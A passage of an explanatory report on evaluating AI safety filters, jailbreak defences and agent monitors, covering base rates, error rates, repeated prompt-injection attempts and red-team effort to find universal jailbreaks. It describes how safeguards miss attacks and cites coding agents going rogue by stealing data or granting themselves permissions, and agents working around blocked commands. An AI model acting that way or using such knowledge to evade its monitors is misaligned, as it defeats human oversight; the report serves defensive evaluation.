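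WildGuard and LLM Guard are harder to rank because WildGuard catches 7 percentage points more of the harmful messages but also flags 14 points more of the harmless ones. If LLM Guard's developer lowered its threshold until it also flagged 39 percent of the harmless messages, its recall could be higher or lower than WildGuard's. A fair comparison would set both filters to the same false-positive rate on the same harmless cases and compare their recall. If a filter's setting is fixed, testers can only report its recall and false-positive rate and let buyers decide which error is worse for them.

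All four false-positive rates are high partly because the harmless examples closely resemble the harmful ones, so LLM Guard's rate does not mean that it would flag a quarter of ordinary messages.

Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives, then chose the thresholds within those limits that caught the most attempts in their jailbreak dataset. This makes designs easier to compare, but tuning a filter on the test data can slightly inflate its score. Choosing thresholds on a separate dataset avoids the problem.

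A fixed test can also show when a newer version of a filter has got worse at something. Kang and colleagues found that average F1 on a set of Instagram-related risks rose from 0.294 to 0.605 across four generations of Meta's LlamaGuard, but F1 on hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third generation to 0.734 in the fourth. A company that mainly needs to block hate speech might reasonably keep the older filter.

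The same researchers tested how well five leading filters withstand attack. They kept only harmful examples that all five had caught, so each filter started with 100 percent recall, and then added text designed to fool the filters. On average, WildGuard missed about 20 percent of the altered examples, while the 5B version of Granite Guardian missed about 93 percent. Recall on plain harmful requests was therefore a poor predictor of recall under attack.

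Scores on the same prompts aren't comparable if the rest of the procedure differs. AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* reports results for 81 models on 400 harmful requests, each put to the model directly. The original HarmBench evaluation applied 16 kinds of attack to the requests and used a different model to judge the answers. A developer could quote a "HarmBench score" from either procedure, and the direct version would usually be easier to pass.

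### One score for refusals and answers

A model that refuses everything would get the highest score on a benchmark that rewards only refusals, so some benchmarks include harmless requests that look dangerous. AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a benchmark of 450 prompts that pairs such requests with unsafe ones.

The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026 combines both kinds of error in one number. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives the first more weight. At launch, the index covered 56 models and used four public evaluations, plus one that the company developed to test whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques.

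Suppose a weighted average gives refusals of harmful requests an invented weight of 70 percent and answers to harmless ones the other 30 percent. One model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and answers 80 percent of harmless ones. Another refuses 89 percent and answers 94 percent. Both score 90.5, yet the second lets through more than twice as many harmful requests, and the first refuses more than three times as many harmless ones. A children's education service and a hospital might choose different models, but they couldn't make that choice from the combined score alone.

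Averaging over subjects can also hide a serious weakness. The Risk Index on CAIS's dashboard averages six tests on a scale of 0 to 100, where lower is safer. A model that scored 15 on every test would tie with one that scored 5 on five tests and 65 on the sixth. Most readers would want to know about the 65 if that test measured help with biological weapons.

The Safety Index also measures different things for different models. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' services, so any filters on those services can contribute to the score. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers without safety classifiers. The company says this simulates what a motivated wrongdoer could do, and someone who downloads a model can leave the filter off. The open-weight scores are useful for judging that risk, but less useful to a business that plans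 to run such a model behind a filter, because its system would be better protected than the one tested.

For the first version of its index, Artificial Analysis chose harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and other subjects where the right response is a matter of judgment. This makes the labels easier to agree on, but it also excludes many borderline requests. The wide safety margin on Fable 5's filters mostly affects borderline requests, so two products could score alike on the index but treat a biologist or penetration tester very differently.

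### How many cases are enough

Any test set is a sample of the requests that someone could have written. If a filter catches 95 of 100 harmful prompts, it might catch 92 or 97 of the next 100. A 95 percent *confidence interval* is a range calculated so that, if testers repeated the test many times, about 95 percent of their ranges would contain the filter's true recall. For a recall of *p* measured on *n* independent cases, the usual approximation is:

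*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

| Result | Recall | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 95% | 90.7% to 99.3% |
| 9,500 of 10,000 | 95% | 94.6% to 95.4% |

If a filter catches 95 of 100 test prompts, the 95 percent Wilson interval for its catch rate is 88.8 to 97.8 percent, so it could plausibly miss anywhere from 2 to 11 percent of such prompts in the long run. The Wilson interval is more accurate than the normal approximation for small tests with few misses. Testing a hundred times as many prompts makes the interval about ten times narrower.

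Real benchmarks can be this small. AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* describes 100 blunt requests about severe harms and reports results for 81 models. A gap of two or three points between two models on a test of that size could easily be due to chance.

Running both products on the same cases makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose one filter catches 950 of 1,000 harmful prompts and another catches 930. If each had its own set of prompts, the difference would be 2 points, with a margin of error of 2.1, so it could be chance. Now suppose both had the same prompts, and 25 got past only the second filter while 5 got past only the first. The margin of error shrinks to about 1.1 points, so the first filter is clearly ahead. It shrinks because most of the luck in how hard the prompts are affects both filters equally. Outsiders need the result for every item to do this calculation, and AIMS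 Lab publishes those results for the benchmarks it hosts.

These formulas assume that the cases are independent, but variants of the same question usually aren't. A filter that fails to recognize one question about a chemical will probably miss many disguised versions of it too. Anthropic's synthetic jailbreaks all came from ten questions. In the human red-teaming of the earlier prototype, which used a different set of ten, success depended heavily on the question. There were only 4 reported jailbreaks for the hardest question and more than 30 for the easiest.

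Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an *effective* number of cases. If each question has *m* variants, and ρ measures how strongly the results for variants of one question go together (from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results), then:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

The table applies the formula to 10,000 prompts, made up of 1,000 variants of each of ten questions, at a measured recall of 95 percent. The values of ρ are invented.

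| ρ | Effective number of cases | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | ±0.4 points |
| 0.01 | about 910 | ±1.4 points |
| 0.05 | about 196 | ±3.1 points |
| 0.2 | about 50 | ±6 points |

Even a weak correlation (ρ) between variants of the same question makes a test far less precise than one with the same number of independent items. Writing new questions helps much more than adding variants, because ten questions can never be worth more than 10 ÷ ρ independent items, or 200 when ρ is 0.05, however many variants each has.

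Sharma and colleagues calculated their published error bars as if every attempt were independent. That is reasonable for estimating how the classifiers would handle more disguised versions of the same ten questions, but the bars are probably too narrow for estimating recall on chemical-weapons questions in general.

Large benchmarks can also be repetitive in that many items separate strong models from weak ones in the same way. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. For several of the benchmarks, about ten items were enough to estimate a model's full score, with each item chosen based on the model's earlier answers. Three underlying traits, one of them a general strictness about refusing, explained most of the differences between models. Averaging several benchmarks may therefore measure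 the same trait several times.

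## The case for counting at real base rates

Many fixed test sets contain as many harmful cases as harmless ones, or no harmless cases at all. Security staff, content reviewers and others who have to act on alarms see a very different mix. They consider a detection rate useless without the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic and the base rate of the harm. Computer security researchers made this argument more than twenty years ago.

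### Two intrusions a day

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the argument to software that searches a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small network with a couple of dozen users. Each day it produces 1,000,000 log records and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. About twenty records in a million therefore belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 0.002 percent. A single security officer, who probably has other duties, responds to the alarms.

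| False-alarm rate | Recall | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | about 2% |

Losing 30 points of recall costs only 8 points of precision, whereas a hundredfold rise in the false-alarm rate makes nearly every alarm false. At 1 in 1,000, the officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. (Axelsson counts ten records as one event, so there are 100,000 events a day.)

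The precision formula shows why when it is rewritten in terms of odds:

odds that a flagged case is harmful = odds that any case is harmful × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

Raising recall from 70 percent to its maximum of 100 percent improves the odds that an alarm is real by a factor of only 1.4. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 improves them by a factor of 100. Axelsson concluded that a detector's performance is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, rather than its ability to recognize intrusions. Security teams should therefore compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to catch, because almost any detector looks good when its false alarms are compared with the huge number of harmless events.

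Axelsson then checked published test results against the required false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Several detectors raised false alarms 10 to 1,000 times too often. A few came close, including the best of those that look for known attack patterns. Axelsson had assumed the base rate and called for real measurements to replace that assumption.

### Precision in a new setting

It is usually hard to measure how far a detector's precision falls in a new setting, because nobody knows which of its detections are real. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) tests a detector whose detections can be checked. The detector, which is unrelated to AI harms, scans stock-index futures prices for sudden moves caused by scheduled US economic announcements, and official calendars show when those announcements took place. The researchers ran it on three sets of dates.

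| Dates searched | Number | Share with a real announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 100% | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs reports) | 200 | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 (inflation reports) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 18.3% |

A tester who averaged the detector's precision on the first two sets would have expected 95.5 percent on the third. The precision formula predicted 17.7 percent, and the measured precision was 18.3 percent. The detector's false-positive rate was about 36 percent, but no one could have measured this on the Federal Reserve dates, because every one of them had a real announcement.

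The prediction was more accurate because Huang and colleagues used the detector's recall on the third set, which a buyer would not know in advance. With the 90 percent recall from the Federal Reserve dates, the formula gives about 23 percent, which is still far closer to the actual result than 95.5 percent. A safety filter with a 36 percent false-positive rate on ordinary traffic would be unusable, so the size of the drop doesn't indicate what AI companies should expect. But the cause of the drop applies to any detector, and testing a filter only on harmful prompts has the same limitation as testing a detector only on Federal Reserve meetings.

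The other two studies concern AI more directly. Ho and colleagues calculated what would happen if a defence against faked callers prevented 90 percent of attacks and interrupted 1 percent of harmless calls. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that watch coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own, for rogue behaviour such as stealing data or giving themselves extra permissions. The best monitor used a language model to judge each step the agent took, and had a recall of 95.4 percent and a false-positive rate of 5.6 percent.

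| Base rate | Precision, faked-caller defence | Precision, best coding-agent monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1% | 88.8% | 60% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Felicia and colleagues report only the 60 percent, which they describe as the monitor's precision at a realistic base rate. That base rate, 8.1 percent, is the share of rogue runs in their own test set (639 of 7,935). They call it conservative because reported failure rates on other benchmarks range from 24 to 82 percent, but those benchmarks use tasks chosen to provoke failures. Felicia and colleagues also say that genuine rogue events are too rare in real logs for statistical evaluation. If one run in a thousand went rogue, about 59 of every 60 alarms would be false.

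A weaker monitor in the same study matched the agent's steps against 847 fixed rules. It caught 86 percent of rogue runs but also flagged 78 percent of clean ones, so an alarm raises the chance that a run is rogue only from the base rate of 8.1 percent to 8.9 percent.

The 5.6 percent false-positive rate is also uncertain. It comes from 6 false alarms in 108 clean runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 12 percent. Establishing the very low false-positive rates needed when harms are rare takes much larger tests. To show with 95 percent confidence that a filter flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless cases, a tester must run it on about 30,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. A developer can collect that many without difficulty, since ordinary traffic is almost entirely harmless.

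Estimating the base rate is harder. Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision across a plausible range of base rates, and separately for situations with different base rates. They also point out that a company can raise the base rate by checking only high-risk moments, such as requests to transfer money. In their example, raising the base rate tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, improves precision about as much as cutting false alarms tenfold.

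### Alarms and the people who read them

False alarms also reduce how much harm a monitor stops, because people start to ignore it. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but cited research on the operators of power stations and other industrial plants. That research suggested that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half of its alarms are false.

A recent experiment supports this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed such requests. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and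 about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The requests in this study were not alarms, since they mostly concerned routine commands. They resemble the output of a monitor that flags nearly everything. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and Anthropic was using the results to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check. Still, the results suggest that a monitor's recall on a test set can greatly overstate how much harm the monitor and its reviewers stop together:

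share of harm stopped = monitor's recall × share of real alarms that reviewers act on

If reviewers acted on half the real alarms, a monitor with 95 percent recall would stop 47.5 percent of the harm. If reviewers did no better than the testers, the monitor would stop about 13 percent.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

A company that knows its base rate and error rates can choose a threshold by comparing costs. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a paper on monitors that read an AI agent's internal activity, describes two methods. One chooses the threshold that maximizes the benefit of catches minus the costs of false alarms and monitoring. The other chooses the threshold with the highest recall that keeps the false-positive rate within a set limit. The paper uses the second because its experiments did not measure costs.

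The first method requires a dollar cost for each outcome. Suppose a missed harmful conversation costs $10,000 on average, a false alarm costs $2 in user frustration, and a human review costs $5. The table applies these invented costs to the three thresholds in the million-conversation example, where 100 conversations are harmful.

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
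| High (80% recall) | $200,000 | $1,000 | $2,900 | about $204,000 |
| Middle (95% recall) | $50,000 | $10,000 | $25,500 | about $85,500 |
| Low (99% recall) | $10,000 | $60,000 | $150,500 | about $220,500 |

The middle threshold is the cheapest, although the low one has a better detection rate. Each additional catch costs about $2,100 in extra false alarms and reviews when moving from the high threshold to the middle one, and about $44,000 when moving from the middle to the low. The middle threshold is therefore the best of the three if a miss costs between $2,100 and $44,000. The low threshold is best if a miss costs more than that, and the high one is best if it costs less.

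These limits depend on the base rate. If only 10 of the million conversations were harmful, each additional catch would cost about ten times as much, and a miss would have to cost more than $21,000 to justify even the middle setting. Two companies with the same filter and the same costs could therefore be right to set different thresholds if their base rates differ.

A company comparing filters should also compare them near the threshold it plans to use. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested whether models detect unsafe content and factual errors better when they reason before giving a verdict. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but at thresholds strict enough to keep the false-positive rate very low, the models had better recall without it. According to the paper, real products often need a false-positive rate below 1 percent. A buyer who chose by overall accuracy could therefore end up with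 the worse detector for that use.

### Screening in two stages

When real attacks are rare, acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a middle course, in which waiting-time policies determine how a company responds to alarms. AI companies often use a second check instead. A cheap first filter examines everything and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate one, and the system acts only if the second filter agrees. The rates then multiply:

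- combined recall = recall of the first stage × recall of the second
- combined false-positive rate = false-positive rate of the first stage × false-positive rate of the second

The second-stage rates in these formulas apply only to cases that the first stage flagged. Those cases are harder than average, so a filter's rates on ordinary traffic are a poor substitute. If both filters make the same mistakes, the second one removes few false alarms.

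The final system that Cunningham and colleagues built has two stages. The first is a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the internal activity of the model it protects. Running the probe adds almost no computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. The second stage combines the probe's score with the score from a separate classifier. The researchers found that the probe's scores overlapped less with a separate classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers overlapped with each other, which makes shared mistakes less likely.

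The system ran on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on December 1, 2025, in a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without enforcing them. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. The table shows what these rates would mean for a million conversations with 100 harmful ones, using invented recall figures of 99 percent for the probe and 95 percent for the full system.

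| | Flagged | Harmful among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 55,000 | 99 | 0.2% |
| Both stages | 500 | 95 | 19% |

The second stage loses 4 catches and removes about 54,500 flags. The full system needed about one-fortieth of the computing power of a single large classifier run on everything.

The 0.05 percent flag rate does not determine precision, the share of flags that are correct. If only 10 of the million conversations were harmful, at most 10 of the 500 flags could be correct, and precision would be 2 percent or less. Requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, which this system targets, may well be that rare.

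Most of the fall from the original system's 0.38 percent refusal rate seems to have come from changes other than using two stages. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with newer training and thresholds, it refused 0.073 percent of production traffic. A two-stage version without the probe refused 0.036 percent, less than the final system. These comparisons are rough because the systems did not all protect the same model.

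A second stage can also greatly reduce recall. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both error rates for the automatic check that replaced approval requests. The check looks for commands that go beyond what the user authorized, such as deleting shared files after a vague request to clean up.

| | Harmless commands blocked | Dangerous commands missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8.5% | 6.6% |
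| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If one command in a thousand were dangerous, the second stage would raise precision from about 1 percent to 17 percent, but it would let through more than twice as many dangerous commands. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

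### When low precision is acceptable

Developers of filters for catastrophic harms reply that a filter with low precision can still be worth running, which is why Anthropic gave Fable 5's biology filter a wide safety margin. By this reasoning, a filter can be worth running even if 98 percent of its flags are wrong, as long as it prevents more harm than its false alarms cause.

The cost of a false alarm depends heavily on the response to it. Anthropic says an answer from a weaker model is a far better experience than a refusal. In the cost example, moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 4 catches and about 25,000 false alarms. The table shows the cost of each extra catch under three responses to an alarm, again with invented prices.

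| Response to a flag | Cost of a false alarm | Cost per extra catch |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from a weaker model | $0.05 | about $310 |
| Refusal and human review | $7 | about $44,000 |
| Account ban | $200 | about $1.25 million |

If one missed request in 100,000 leads to an attack that does $10 billion of damage, the average miss costs $100,000. At that cost, the lower threshold is worthwhile if flagged users get a weaker model or a human review, but not if they get banned. Automatically rerouting them to a weaker model also avoids Axelsson's problem of the overworked security officer, because nobody has to read the alarms.

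Claude Code's automatic check also lets work continue after a mistaken block. When it blocks a command, the agent usually finds another way to do the task, and the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In a session with 200 checked commands, a 0.4 percent false-positive rate gives about a 55 percent chance of at least one mistaken block. If every mistaken block ended the session, the tool would be nearly unusable for long tasks.

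This reply is persuasive for reroutes and other mild responses, but it still depends on counts at real base rates, because nobody can tell whether false alarms are justified without knowing how many there are. The estimated damage from a miss is also very uncertain. If one missed request in 10 million led to the $10 billion attack, the average miss would cost $1,000, and only the reroute would be worthwhile.

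Average costs can also hide a heavy burden on a few people. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* notes that a filter can stay within its overall limit on false positives and still exceed that limit for particular groups of tasks. If a filter flags nearly everything a biologist asks, that person loses the stronger model for work, which is a much greater loss than five cents a conversation.

Finally, people avoid safeguards that interrupt them too often. Before making the automatic check the default in Claude Code, Anthropic found that 25 percent of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all approval requests. Users of Fable 5 cannot turn off its filters, but they can switch to a competitor's model, which may have weaker ones.

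## The case for measuring what a determined attacker needs

Counting at real base rates treats each request as a separate event. That works for false alarms, which mostly affect people who aren't trying to beat the filter. But someone who wants help with a weapon will rephrase a blocked request, try again and keep whatever works. People who test safeguards by attacking them therefore tend to distrust averages over attempts, and would rather know how long a skilled attacker needs to find a working method, how many harmful tasks it works on, and how much damage it could do.

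### Trying again

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Here (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that every attempt fails. In Anthropic's 2025 test, 4.4 percent of synthetic jailbreaks got past the classifiers. At that rate, ten attempts give a 36 percent chance of at least one success, 16 give a better than even chance, and 100 give about 99 percent.

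Attempts are rarely independent, though, because a filter may block some requests every time and others almost never. Suppose a filter always blocks 90 out of 100 harmful requests and lets each of the rest through 44 percent of the time. The average success rate is again 4.4 percent, but repetition helps an attacker much less because only 10 of the requests can ever get through.

| Attempts per request | If attempts are independent | If 90 of 100 requests never succeed |
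|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 36% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |

More generally, if request *i* has its own success rate *pᵢ*, the share of requests that succeed within *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*k*. That average is never higher than the formula's result for the average rate, so the formula overstates what repetition alone can do. The formula can also understate what an attacker can do, because it assumes the tenth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, but people learn from failures.

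Repeated attempts also make the attacker more likely to be detected. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding and each failure has a chance *b* of getting the account banned, the chance of succeeding before a ban is *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *b*). With *p* at 4.4 percent, this chance is about 32 percent when *b* is 10 percent and about 8 percent when *b* is 50 percent. A success rate per attempt leaves out the effect of bans, whereas a measure of effort would include the work of opening new accounts.

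Measuring what a determined attacker needs matters more for some harms than for others. Few people who ask a chatbot for an insulting message will try a hundred times, so the average per attempt describes that kind of misuse fairly well. That average is a poor guide to harms where one success is enough.

### Success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Some of the most detailed public figures on repeated attempts concern *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Anthropic's June 2026 system card gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark with 19 scenarios. Three Claude models tied at 0.1 percent on a single attempt. Within 100 attempts, the rate was 4.8 percent for Mythos 5, 6.1 percent for Mythos Preview and 9.6 percent for Opus 4.8. The twofold difference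 between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 was not visible in the single-attempt figures, partly because of rounding, since 0.1 percent can mean anything from 0.05 to 0.15 percent.

The table compares several published results with the formula's predictions. The figures for Opus 4.5, an older model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the last three rows come from Anthropic's July and September cards. The benchmarks differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

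| Model | One attempt | More attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 9.6% within 100 | 5% to 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 | about 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 | 0.7% to 2% |

The formula's estimate is roughly right when success is very rare, but far too high for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where some scenarios must have been much easier to break than others. The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 still rose from 4.7 percent with one attempt to 63 percent with 100.

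These figures still depend on the test set. In July, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time. In September it reported 4.8 percent for the same model, on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0 percent is also an average across settings. The rate is 4.1 percent when the agent operates a computer through its screen, 0.3 percent in coding and 0.0 percent when it uses other software tools, so an attacker who can choose the setting will choose computer use.

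Anthropic also reports how many scenarios an automated attacker from Gray Swan broke at least once when given 200 attempts at each. The table gives the results for models that reasoned before answering and had no extra safeguards.

| Model and setting | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, coding | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
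| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

All of the roughly 15 successes against Opus 5 were in one scenario, where about 7.5 percent of attempts worked. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. A developer who saw only the overall success rate of 0.54 percent might look for a small weakness in every scenario instead of a larger one in a single scenario.

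The two measures can move in opposite directions. Extra safeguards cut successful attacks on Mythos 5 in coding from 0.45 to 0.41 percent of attempts, but the number of scenarios broken at least once rose from 8 to 11. Anthropic attributes the rise to scenarios that went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, and found that the rise could easily be chance.

This automated attacker is stronger than most real ones in some ways, because it practises on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts without being banned. But in the coding tests it had practised against earlier models, so the results may understate what it could do after practising on the current one.

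Few companies publish such figures. VentureBeat compared four developers' documents from spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how prompt-injection success rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

### Hours without a universal jailbreak

Human red-teaming measures effort more directly, because developers can record how long testers take to find a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works across a whole class of harmful requests. Such a method is more dangerous than a jailbreak that gets only one answer, because weapons work involves many questions and the attacker can reuse the method for each one.

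| Safeguards tested | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, prototype | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Constitutional Classifiers, public demo | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak |
| Second generation, final system | Over 1,700 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, public bounty | About 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two for single tasks |

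Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. Nobody claimed the reward in two months, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, the company opened a week-long public demo with eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants passed all eight, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline.

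The 3,700-hour estimate also depends on whom Anthropic counted. Anthropic included only the 339 people who got past at least one question, to exclude those with little skill. Counting all 13,960 users gives more than 10,000 hours for the same universal jailbreak.

For the second generation, Cunningham and colleagues also counted lesser failures. They called an attack a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got answers to more than five of the eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This lets them compare how often designs fail, even if nobody breaks them completely.

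| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage version, without the probe | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

The second design seems twice as robust as the first, but that estimate rests on only two failures. At the first design's failure rate, a test of 226,000 queries would find two or fewer failures about one time in five. The time to discovery also suggests that the second design is more robust, but on even less data. Four attacks on the first design got answers to all eight questions at half detail, after an average of 27 hours by the testers' own reports. Only one attack on the second design did so, after 100 hours.

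The final system had the lowest vulnerability rate, and no attack got it to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. An attack that got full answers to only seven would not count as a success by that criterion.

If discoveries come at a steady rate and testers make none in *n* hours, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3 ÷ *n* per hour. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours is therefore compatible with a rate of one every 570 hours, and ten people working full time would work that many hours in about a week and a half. Finding none in 3,000 hours, as with the prototype, is compatible with a rate of one every 1,000 hours.

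The demo suggests that the rate isn't steady. If each of the four complete passes had been equally likely on any of the seven days, the chance of all four coming in the last two days would have been about 1 in 150. The prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may have attracted more effort, but people also build on what they learned earlier. So a total of 1,700 hours from many people who each stop after 20 is weak evidence of what one person could do in 200.

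The limit also applies only to attackers like the ones tested. Nobody in the bounty program found a method that got the two-stage version to answer every question in full, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. A limit on the rate of discovery also doesn't restrict how many people use a method after it is found. If someone spends 570 hours finding a method and then publishes it, the next person may need only a few minutes to use it.

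Testing of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters shows how much the attacker matters. Participants in the public bounty made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each for a single, simpler task. Anthropic said that breaking the filters was extremely difficult but not impossible, though it could have advertised that they stopped 99.998 percent of attempts. It also cautioned that participants couldn't automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, and that they were attacking a similar set of filters on Opus 4.8.

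Two outside groups then tested the final launch version. One, which Anthropic doesn't name, reported that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-question requests, even when the group used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The other, the UK government's AI Security Institute, took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a complete one. The institute warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods and hadn't finished testing. Still, experts needed only hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on single questions, even though the 30 known ones had failed in the other group's test.

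Anthropic said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. That claim is more useful than a percentage because outsiders can test it, provided it also specifies what counts as a break. The institute's result falls short of Anthropic's expectation if single answers count as a break, but no one had achieved a reliable, complete attack by the time Fable 5 launched.

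### No successes in 720 attempts

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of prompt injection tests it had commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs. The tests targeted Claude Code's auto mode, the automatic check that replaced approval requests. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

A result of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* for which a run of *n* failures would still happen 5 percent of the time, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The answer depends on how many independent trials the 720 attempts are worth. If ρ again measures how closely results within a scenario go together, the adjustment for repeated variants of a question gives these limits:

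| ρ | Effective number of trials | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all attempts independent) | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | about 257 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | about 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 (repeats add nothing) | 72 | 4% |

The other prompt-injection results suggest that outcomes cluster strongly within scenarios, so the limit of 0.4 percent is probably too low. Publishing "0.00%" implies more precision than even 720 independent trials could provide.

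The test also shows little about what auto mode adds. With no permission checks or extra safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, auto mode could have prevented only about 2 successful attacks in 2,160 attempts. On tests where more depended on the check itself, auto mode let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers and 7 percent of synthetic attacks written by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The 7 percent was measured after Anthropic had strengthened auto mode against some of those attacks.

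OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with a comparable automatic check, had a success rate of 5.83 percent (42 of 720). That difference is too large to be chance unless the successes all came from a handful of scenarios.

Trajectory Labs kept its scenarios from Anthropic, so the company couldn't have tuned auto mode to them. But the attacks had been optimized against an older model, Opus 4.7. The zero therefore measures how often attacks developed against one model work on another, while a determined attacker would work on the current system. Willison called Anthropic's prompt-injection results "big claims" and would "love to believe" that the company had solved the problem. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that a later targeted test against Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in three or four of every five runs, on very small samples. Both results can be right, because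 the upper limit of 4 percent applies to the success rate of attacks like those in the test set, and the best attack someone can find may succeed more often.

### Scoring severity

Two jailbreaks that take equally long to find can differ enormously in importance. One may get the model to explain a well-known software flaw, and another may let a beginner attack hundreds of companies. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale rates each jailbreak on four axes:

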